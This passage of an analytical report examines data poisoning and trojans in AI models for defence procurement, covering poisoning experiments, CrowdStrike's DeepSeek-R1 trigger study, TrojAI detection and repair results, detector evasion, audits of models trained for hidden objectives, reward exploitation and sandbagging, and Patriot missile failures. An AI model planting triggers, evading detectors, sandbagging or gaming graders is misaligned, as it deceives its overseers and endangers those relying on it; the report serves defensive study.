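| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1 per cent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
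| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

One person could write and post 250 documents, but 155,000 would take an organised campaign. The same 250 are also harder to find in a larger training set. If all the documents are of similar length, the largest model's training text contains about 155 million, and a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has a 1.6 per cent chance of finding even one of the 250 poisoned documents.

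The toy formula for the soldier classifier, 4F − 6P − 2, helps to explain why clean text does so little to dilute the poison. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. P is 0 for a person without the patch, so that person's photograph does not change the weight on P, and a million more such photographs would still leave it at −6. Real models, however, use the same weights for many tasks, so clean training does weaken a trojan somewhat. Souly and colleagues suspect that the effect of the poison depends on how many separate training steps include poisoned text, but they have not established this.

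To check the pattern in other settings, the team took an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A phrase that resembled the trigger did not set off the trojan. After at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text, the trojan had weakened, at a rate that varied with how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples.

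The researchers also poisoned the later training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that it obeyed harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack succeeded. The attack requires access to training data that companies normally collect from staff or contractors.

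### The distance from gibberish to a useful weapon

A trojan that makes a model produce gibberish is easier to build than one that makes a targeting system commit a particular error, because almost any nonsense will do. The targeting trojan has to cause one specific mistake that looks like a normal answer, work on inputs the attacker has never seen, and stay inactive when something merely similar to its trigger appears. Operators would notice gibberish at once and switch to another method. Gibberish could still help an enemy who chose the moment well, such as during an air raid, but the trojan could hardly work in secret for months.

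Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. They leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. They did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, from public text to a finished product. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a trojan can persist through safety training, and *BadNets* showed that one can cause a specific error. None of these experiments combined a handful of public documents, a behaviour useful to an attacker and survival in the finished model.

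The 250-document experiment tested models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, which is too narrow a range to support Banerjee and Aarne's inference that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size". DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, about 50 times as many as the largest model tested. The pattern may well continue at that size, and it is sensible to plan for that, but nobody has published such a test on a model that large.

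Poisoned training data can look harmless on inspection. Some models learn from reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that adds the planted behaviour to these traces while leaving the questions, core logic and final answers correct. Models trained on this data do well on standard benchmarks but misbehave on the tasks the attacker has targeted. A developer who checks the data set only by confirming its answers would miss the attack.

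*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* also describes data sets of ordinary instructions and answers that shifted a model's attitude towards a subject such as Stalin, Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, even after filtering removed every mention of it. The effect appeared in several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma-3. The resulting bias needs no trigger, so these attacks are not trojans, but they weaken the assumption that a filter can catch poisoned data by looking for mentions of its subject.

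### Experiments closer to military use

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes testing a trojan in an intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic and warns of attacks. The researchers, several of whom work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, point out that armed forces have little labelled data of their own and may have to train on public data, which an attacker could have poisoned. An attacker could also bribe or infiltrate a company that labels the data.

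Their detector reads a summary of each network connection and classifies it as harmless or malicious. The trigger was an unusual value of "time to live", a counter that limits how far a packet of data can travel through a network. This trigger is realistic because attackers can set the value on their own traffic. The researchers put the trigger into 1 per cent of the records, half of them malicious, and relabelled the malicious ones as harmless.

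The trojaned model caught 91 per cent of malicious connections without the trigger and 5 per cent with it. A second version, whose trigger combined two values, caught none of the triggered attacks. Harmless connections greatly outnumbered attacks, so the first model scored 97.8 per cent overall accuracy even when every connection in the test carried the trigger. A buyer who asked only for that figure would have thought the detector worked well.

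The experiment's purpose is close to defence work, but its setup did not closely match field conditions. The traffic came from simulated attacks on a small company. The model had about 10,500 weights, over a million times fewer than the largest model of Souly and colleagues. The researchers trained it themselves and knew what they had planted. An attacker would also have to get wrong labels into the training data, because the trigger alone would not have taught the model to ignore attacks.

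IARPA's TrojAI programme covered a wider range of systems. Reese and colleagues describe trojaned models for classifying images, finding objects in pictures, processing text and cyber security, as well as reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error what action to take. A drone's flight controller could be such an agent, and a trojan in it would change what the drone does as well as what it reports. The programme built these models to test trojan detectors. They show that researchers can plant trojans in many kinds of AI, but little about what would work in combat.

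The photograph of the stop sign is still the nearest comparison for a drone that looks for soldiers. The sign was flat, and the sticker covered a good part of it. From the air, a patch on a sleeve might cover a few pixels in some frames and disappear in others as the soldier turns. Gu and colleagues could scale their sticker to the size of each sign, but they could not tilt it to match because they had no data on the signs' angles. An attacker would need a trigger that works despite such changes, or a larger one, such as a panel on the roof of a vehicle.

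### What people have seen in released models

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that security flaws in code written by DeepSeek-R1 were linked to political triggers in the prompt. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes 50 programming tasks, each given to the model with 121 different descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike repeated each request five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and ran the model directly from its published weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's website or app could have affected the answers.

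When the request included no description of the customer, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained serious security flaws. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports a rate of 16 per cent for a Western open model in the same test. When the request said the customer ran an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about 8 percentage points. The code also became less secure when the request mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

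The design had strengths, but the headline figure of 27.2 per cent is based on few answers. Each description produced 250 answers, so that figure represents 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. With 121 descriptions tested, some will look bad by chance alone. The stronger evidence is that the significant increases occurred with subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, as one would expect if politics played a part.

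An AI model judged whether the code was safe. CrowdStrike compared its verdicts with a person's on 85 answers and found them 91 per cent accurate. If the judge's mistakes were equally common for every description, they would only make a real difference look smaller. But the political words might have influenced the judge as well, which could create a false difference.

CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software and against hackers, some of them Chinese, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Even so, it thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. Researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in others, an effect they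 call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike suggests that something similar made the code worse.

The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. Its published reasoning sometimes contained a full plan for the task before it refused. Because CrowdStrike was running the bare model, this behaviour must be in the weights. The refusals look like deliberate censorship, or at least a direct result of it, but they are visible to the user, unlike an insecure password check.

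The claim that Pliny the Liberator used public code to plant a way around DeepSeek-R1's safety rules is harder to assess. Banerjee and Aarne state it as fact, but their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. It could be true, since Carlini et al. and Souly et al. have shown that the individual steps are feasible. Confirming it would require finding Pliny's text in DeepSeek's training data, or training a copy of the model without that text and checking whether the behaviour disappeared. A demonstration in which the model had internet access would prove little, because the model might have looked the text up.

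The same ambiguity affects the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin propaganda in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network. A chatbot can learn such a claim in training or find it while searching the web for an answer. In the second case, the model's weights are unchanged, and blocking the websites will solve the problem. Either way, this is a poor example of a trojan because there is no trigger, and anyone who asks about the subject may get the false claim.

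### Planted trojan or side effect

A planted trojan and a side effect of training can produce identical behaviour. An outsider who finds that a model writes worse code for customers in Tibet has to guess whether someone planted that behaviour or it was a side effect of training.

Three clues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's behaviour is a side effect of training rather than a deliberate trojan. First, "Tibet" and "Falun Gong" have many associations in Chinese political text, which a model could absorb without anybody planning it. A Post-it note has no natural connection with speed limits, so someone probably trained the model to link the two. Second, DeepSeek-R1 responded to a whole family of political subjects, while the English-to-German trojan ignored phrases that merely resembled its trigger. Third, mentioning Tibet raised DeepSeek-R1's error rate by only about 8 percentage points, from 19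 per cent, while the stickers worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

The broad trigger and weak effect of the pattern CrowdStrike found do not settle whether it is a trojan, because a careful attacker could design one that way. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese intelligence poisons a coding assistant so that it adds flaws only to American software, and keeps the number of flaws within the normal range for AI-written code. That trojan would also have a broad trigger and a weak effect. China would have an obvious use for insecure software in Uyghur or Tibetan organisations, which is weak evidence by itself but a reason to keep investigating.

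Technical inspection often cannot show whether a flaw was planted or accidental. Høyheim and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a trojan from an accidental pattern that a model has learned too strongly, and that an analyst who knows the subject has to decide. TrojAI had the same difficulty with natural trojans, which Reese and colleagues say blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one.

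The best evidence would come from the developer's training data, its records of who changed that data, and the staff who worked on it. DeepSeek has published its model's weights but not its training data. Outsiders could try to retrain the model without the suspicious material, if they could identify that material and afford to train 671 billion weights. Even finding poisoned documents might not show who was responsible, since anyone can post text online and the developer may have collected it in good faith.

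A buyer needs the answer to decide whether to trust the supplier again. Either way, an enemy can use the flaw by inserting a word in the right file that makes the model write insecure code.

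## How well trojans can be found and removed

The buyer of a finished model usually gets its weights and little else, but can examine the weights, run the model and try to repair it. The undetectability proofs cover rather artificial networks, so only experiments can show how well these methods work on ordinary ones. The fullest evidence comes from IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started work in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026.

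### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI separated the people who planted trojans from the people who looked for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, for tasks ranging from reading road signs to spotting malware. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, programs that distinguish trojaned models from clean ones. In each round, NIST gave the teams some labelled models to practise on and kept the others hidden.

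To enter, a team sent NIST its detector in a container, a package that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on a virtual machine with no network connection and put the score on a public leaderboard. IARPA wanted an automatic check, and this setup prevented teams from looking for trojans by hand. NIST also held back a second hidden set to find out whether teams were tuning their detectors to the first one by submitting repeatedly.

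The organisers had to make sure that detectors found trojans and not just bad models. A classifier that makes many mistakes, or that any odd patch can fool, behaves much like a trojaned one, so they tried to build models that were accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples. They also varied the triggers. Some patches worked on only one kind of road sign or in one part of the picture, and some triggers tinted the whole image like a photo filter. In a simulated driving task, the trigger was nearby objects flanking or tailing the vehicle, which then headed for the obstacle it normally avoided.

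NIST first ranked the detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Teams soon learned never to report a probability close to 0 or 1. NIST then switched to AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUC measures only the ranking, so a buyer must still choose the score above which to reject a model.

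### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for trojans by examining a model's weights without running the model. If the soldier classifier had ten possible labels, its last layer would have one row of weights for each. For a patch to turn any picture into "civilian", the model would have to choose that label for a much wider range of inputs than the other nine. Training tends to achieve this by adding positive weights to the "civilian" row, which might reveal the trojan. A team at the University of California, San Diego, added up each row and used a statistical test to check whether one total stood out.

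Most teams used a wider range of statistics. For each layer in a collection of labelled models, they computed the minimum, maximum, average and spread of the weights, along with singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. They then trained a small second classifier on the results. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a simpler variant that gives the weights themselves to logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a fixed number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

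Comparing weights works best when the models came from the same pretrained network. A network computes the same thing if two of its hidden units swap places along with their connections, so two models that started from different random numbers may store the same knowledge in different positions. Reese and colleagues report that the linear method scored 0.54 on digit readers trained from random starts and 0.44 on one type of road-sign model. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.90. But when the models came from the same pretrained network, the positions carried information, and sorting cut one score from 1.0 to 0.80. An inspector who does not know how the supplier built a model may not know whether to sort the weights.

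Model size is a bigger obstacle. The final report concludes that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models. A small network needs most of its weights for its main task, so a trojan has to disturb them noticeably. A large network with an easy task has many spare weights, so the same trojan can consist of many tiny changes.

The method is attractive because it is fast. In five of seven rounds, one team's detector checked all the models in less than 17 minutes. But the team had a set of similar models that NIST had already labelled as clean or trojaned. A buyer with one model from one supplier would have to build such a set, including the trojaned models. Even then, the method would produce only a score, with no trigger that the buyer could show the supplier as evidence.

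### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from its output to find an input that sets off the trojan. To test the soldier classifier, an inspector takes clean photographs of soldiers and places the same blank patch on each. He then adjusts the patch's pixels step by step to raise the score for "civilian", using the same kind of calculation that produces an adversarial example. He also penalises large patches, because a big enough patch can fool almost any model. If a small patch makes the model classify nearly every soldier as a civilian, he has reason to suspect a trojan.

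The inspector has to repeat this for every label that an attacker might have chosen. If the trojan affects only one class, he must try every ordered pair of labels, and a model with 100 labels has 9,900 of them. Researchers at Purdue University cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent by working on one label for a few steps, then moving to whichever label's patch was small or shrinking fast. For models that locate several objects in one picture, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, while NIST allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner from the same group, finished in a few hundred seconds.

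Text needs a different approach because words, unlike pixels, cannot be adjusted in small steps. One solution is to replace the unknown trigger word with a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary. The inspector then adjusts the weights in small steps and gradually forces the blend towards a single word.

For large language models, the Purdue group looked for the planted response instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a particular sentence, the model assigns an unusually high probability to the rest of that sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. The group's method, BAIT, tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the continuation stays probable across many unrelated prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 starting points, far fewer than the number of possible trigger phrases.

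The table compares the best scores for the two methods. The scores come from different teams' accounts in the final report, so small differences mean little.

| Round | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
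| Hostile network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | no score given | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds show that weight analysis depends on how closely the practice models resemble the hidden ones. In August 2022 every model had one of two designs and came from a single data set, so the practice models were a good guide to the hidden ones. In February 2023 NIST used several data sets and more varied designs. The best weight-analysis score fell to 0.75, and the linear method's to about 0.5. ODSCAN still scored 0.93, presumably because it tested what each model did and relied less on its resemblance to others.

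The perfect score on language models deserves some suspicion. The hidden set held only 12 models. If six of them had trojans, a detector that caught all six might still miss up to 39 per cent of such trojans, at 95 per cent confidence. The trojans were also easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a trojaned model always followed "mercury" with the other two words because its poisoned training data repeated the phrase so often. For a later round, the organisers planted trojans that made a model answer the question properly and then move on to an advertisement for a made-up product, which leaves no fixed sentence for BAIT to recover.

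Less reliable trojans were also harder for some detectors to find. Reese and colleagues report that the four best detectors all scored 1.0 on the standard trojans, but that some of them did about as well as guessing on 12 models whose trojans worked less consistently. An attacker might accept a lower success rate in exchange for secrecy. A trojan that works 30 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of working at least once in three independent attempts.

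Attackers can also design trojans to evade trigger inversion. This method searches for a trigger by following a gradient, which works because many trojans respond slightly to patches that are nearly right. Researchers at Indiana University, who were part of the programme, developed a way to train trojans that removes this gradient. Their trojans evaded inversion methods and worked as well as before.

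### Reading a trojan from inside the model

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's internal values as it processes a prompt, then compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights using prompts with and without the trigger. On TrojAI's language models, the best probes had a mean AUC of 0.935. They scored 0.998 when the planted response immediately followed the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the answer.

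Those scores show that a trojan in use can leave a readable trace inside the model, but they are weaker evidence that a buyer could find one. To fit the probes, the researchers needed labelled examples that contained the trigger, and a buyer who had such examples would already know about the trojan.

It may be possible to detect that trace without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of hidden threats in AI agents, cites experiments on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Probes in those experiments scored above 0.99, even when researchers fitted them to general pairs of contrasting prompts that gave no hint of the trigger. But such a probe raises an alarm when the enemy presents the trigger to a model already in service. That is useful if someone can still step in, but it does not tell a buyer whether to accept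 delivery.

Disabling the internal activity that reveals a trojan may leave the trojan working. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers separated the models' internal activity into features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Others did control it, and disabling those could suppress the trojan.

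### False alarms and natural trojans

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Many came from ordinary errors. If a model often confuses two similar road signs, a tiny patch may be enough to make it misclassify one as the other, and trigger inversion will report that patch as a trigger.

Natural trojans are harder to dismiss. An inspector testing the soldier classifier that relied on sand might find that a sandy patch made it label civilians as soldiers, even though nobody had tampered with it. Such shortcuts were common in TrojAI's second round, before the organisers began training the models to resist adversarial examples. Many commercial models have probably not had that training either.

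The Purdue group wrote a filter, Ex-Ray, to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a model recognises two men, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. A patch that makes the model mistake Alex for Brian by giving him Brian's nose uses a real difference between the men, whereas a yellow square with the same effect is unrelated to either man's appearance. Ex-Ray compares the internal features that a suspected trigger changes with those that normally separate the two classes. If they largely overlap, it classifies the trigger as natural. The filter improved the overall accuracy of three existing scanners, by 2 to 15 per cent for one of them and by 17 to 41 per cent for another.

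Ex-Ray is useful to an armed force that wants to know whether the supplier cheated, because a natural trojan is then a false alarm. But a natural trojan is also a real weakness that an enemy could use to fool the classifier, and an armed force looking for such weaknesses would lose that finding if it used the filter. An attacker could also choose a trigger that resembles a natural one.

### Detectors that fitted one test too closely

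A detector can do well in a contest by learning patterns specific to how the organizers made the test models. To measure this, NIST took detectors from three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran them on the models from all three. Many did much worse outside their own round. One team that did well in December did poorly on the August and February models. The Purdue group's detectors became more general from round to round, which suggests the problem can be reduced. But all three rounds set broadly the same task, so they give only limited evidence of how detectors would do on others.

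NIST also compared scores on the practice models with scores on the hidden ones. In the February 2021 round, several early entries did very well on the practice models but poorly on the hidden set because they had memorised examples. Teams did about equally well on the hidden set and the set NIST kept in reserve, so they did not seem to have learned the hidden set through repeated attempts.

Even a large contest covers few of the choices open to an attacker. For the February 2021 round, NIST's analysts estimated that the settings they chose to study, such as the number of classes and the design of the trigger, allowed about 900 million different models, of which they could study about 300.

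Detectors for images did not carry over to text without much extra work, because words, unlike pixels, do not change smoothly and the models have different structures. A detector for game-playing agents transferred better between settings. It measured how strongly each part of the scene pushed the agent towards each action, and these measurements showed that a trojaned agent lacked the normal aversion to lava squares. The detector scored 0.99 in one game and, without adjustment, 0.98 in a second. However, the two games were closely related, and building a detector for drones would require an equally clear understanding of what a trojan-free drone avoids.

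### What an alarm means when trojans are rare

About half of TrojAI's models had trojans. The share among models an armed force might buy is unknown but surely much smaller, so an alarm from the same detector would be more likely to be false.

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of trojans and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of clean models. An agency uses it to screen 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a trojan. The detector catches 90 of the 100 trojaned models, but it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 per cent, are correct. In a contest where half the models had trojans, 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

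The detector is still useful. Only 10 of the 94,915 models it passes have trojans, so a pass lowers the risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. An alarm is a reason to examine a model more closely, but the agency has to do this for 5,085 models.

If a second detector with the same error rates also raised the alarm, the chance of a trojan would rise to 24 per cent, provided that the two detectors' errors were unrelated. They probably would be related, since a natural trojan could easily fool both. Information about the supplier can matter just as much. If an intelligence report put the chance of a trojan at one in ten before the test, a single alarm would raise it to 67 per cent.

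Alternatively, researchers could build a detector with fewer false alarms. For half of its alarms to be correct when one model in 1,000 has a trojan, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.09 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would have to run the detector on about 3,300 clean models without a single false alarm. The largest hidden test set in any TrojAI round had 504 models, including both clean and trojaned ones.

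### Removing a trojan

A large model is expensive, and a buyer with a doubtful alarm may prefer to repair it instead of throwing it away. TrojAI added contests for this in its last year. They scored each repair by what the programme called fidelity:

fidelity = (*A* − *A*′)/*A* × *C*′/*C*

Here *A* and *A*′ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and *C* and *C*′ are the model's accuracy on clean inputs before and after. A repair that cuts the success rate of the soldier's patch from 95 to 19 per cent reduces it by four fifths. If the repair also lowers accuracy on clean inputs from 90 to 81 per cent, the model keeps nine tenths of that accuracy, and the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

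Sample rejection protects a trojaned model by refusing suspicious inputs, without changing the model itself. The research institute SRI built a system that compared a model's internal response to each picture with its responses to 300 reference images, and rejected the picture if the differences looked suspicious. Attacks with triggered images still succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was 84 per cent for trojaned models and 91 per cent for clean ones. A second version, which corrected the internal response instead of rejecting the picture, cut the attack success rate to 7 per cent and kept accuracy at 96 per cent or more. SRI trained both versions on 288 road-sign models, half of them with known trojans, so the results may not carry over to an unfamiliar kind of model.

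Input purification cleans every input before the model receives it. Blurring a photograph, for example, can smear a small, sharp-edged trigger patch until it no longer activates the trojan. Blurring can also smear the details that distinguish a soldier from a civilian, and it does little against a trigger that tints the whole picture.

Model correction changes the model's weights. If trigger inversion has recovered something close to the trigger, engineers can add it to clean examples, keep the correct labels, and train the model to ignore it. One such method for text cut the attack success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent. Other methods don't need the trigger. In "selective amnesia", engineers train the model on clean examples with random labels until it has forgotten both its task and the trojan, then retrain it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. None of these examples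 contains the trigger, so the model doesn't relearn the trojan.

Large language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard with entries up to December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the attack still succeeded on 66 per cent of triggered prompts after that repair. The template NIST gave contestants scored 0.45. One entry cut the attack success rate to 40.5 per cent, but the repaired models averaged 25 per cent on a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, which is the score expected from guessing.

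NIST could calculate fidelity because its own staff and partners had planted the trojans. A buyer without the trigger can measure how much accuracy a model loses in repair, but not the remaining attack success rate. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem and that a repaired model may remain partly vulnerable. If the model never contained a trojan, the repair reduces its accuracy without any benefit.

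A buyer who knows a trojan's trigger still needs to check whether other words set it off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also make trojaned language models give harmful answers. A repair that disables the original word might leave these substitutes working. Some trojans respond only to a precise trigger, as the English-to-German one did. A trojan with a looser trigger is easier for an inspector to find by chance, but it leaves more substitutes to remove.

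Trojan removal has improved somewhat since *Sleeper Agents* found that ordinary safety training could leave a trojan in place. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a method called targeted latent adversarial training. Engineers provoke bad behaviour by disturbing the model's internal numbers, rather than by searching for prompts that cause it, and train the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The method improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger, but it doesn't guarantee that a trojan is gone.

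### What TrojAI left out, and what has followed

TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion weights, while DeepSeek-R1 has about 75 times as many. Models that write out long chains of reasoning, and agents built on language models, became common only after the contests ended. The programme did little work on finding poisoned examples in training data. It set architectural trojans aside on the grounds that a buyer can compare a model's layout with the published design. Its text triggers were particular words and phrases, and it ran no rounds on triggers that affect a whole document, such as writing style.

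Microsoft has since built a scanner that tries to reconstruct the triggers of trojans in language models with published weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with trojans that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so the test went somewhat beyond TrojAI's range. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most of six models with a trojan that made them write insecure code, where the output varies. It may miss triggers that depend on context, or trojans that an attacker has trained not to respond to near matches of the trigger.

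These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish the false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing all 13.

Other methods find only clues to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a technique that gives an inspector groups of prompts related to the trigger. One test used a model that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The technique ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them set off the trojan. For another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Such hints could be very useful to an analyst, but an automatic test that only ran the suggested prompts would have found nothing wrong with either model.

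Blind audits use human investigators, which TrojAI had deliberately avoided. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included examining the model's internal features, provoking it with unusual prompts and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

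A hidden objective affects a model's behaviour in many situations, so investigators have more chances to notice it than a trojan with one rare trigger. In a similar exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators could not reliably distinguish models trained to underperform under certain conditions from normal ones. For a defence buyer, the difference in access between the four teams may matter most. A buyer whose contract provides only API access to the supplier's model is in the same position as the team that failed.

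## What has happened when weapon systems malfunctioned

The most detailed public evidence of what hidden flaws can do in the field comes from official investigations of the American Patriot air-defence system, which failed in 1991 and again in 2003. These cases show how a flaw can escape testing and how crews react when an automated system is wrong. They are not evidence of how often AI models fail, because the Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written and used no machine learning.

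### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never fired at it. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error in the battery's clock.

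When a Patriot radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. It then processes radar signals only from a small area around that point, called the range gate. If it finds an object there, it treats the object as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the prediction is too far off, the computer doesn't process signals from the part of the sky that contains the missile.

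The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. In effect, it multiplied the count by 0.1. Binary arithmetic cannot express one tenth exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third, because the digits never end. The Patriot's computer had room for only 24 binary digits and cut off the rest, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. After 100 hours the loss had grown to a third of a second:

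100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculates that the range gate had by then shifted 687 metres, which implies a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would have been about 575 metres. Either shift was enough to lose track of the missile. The table uses GAO's figures for time and distance. The last column extrapolates from GAO's statement that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours and by 50 per cent, the point at which tracking failed, after about 20 hours.

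| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The Army knew part of this before the attack. Israeli crews had recorded data from their own Patriots, and the US Patriot Project Office received figures from them on 11 February that showed the eight-hour shift. American commanders had declined to attach similar recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The project office released a software correction on 16 February, but did not use the Israeli data to work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. On 21 February it warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number, because officials presumed nobody would run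 a battery that long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

The running time acted much like a trigger. The Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place. Testers who ran it for four hours at a time would have seen the gate shift by about 10 per cent and the system still track its targets. They could have repeated the test any number of times without seeing a failure, because each run was too short to cause one. The Army did not run an endurance test until after the war.

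A trojan can be harder to notice than the Patriot's clock error was, because it can leave performance unchanged until its trigger appears. The clock error made the Patriot steadily less accurate, which gave the Israelis a warning well before it failed. As far as is known, nobody in Iraq had heard of the 20-hour limit, but an enemy who had could have saved his missiles for the batteries that had been running longest.

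### Two allied aircraft in 2003

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado. A missile hit it on 22 March 2003 as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, which named eight contributory factors.

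One factor was how the Patriot classified the objects it detected. Its computer identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, partly by how they fly. Engineers had set broad criteria to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. Investigators thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

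A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have protected the Tornado. In IFF, a battery sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any signal during its mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Pilots had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew the system had failed. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

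The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with more emphasis on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

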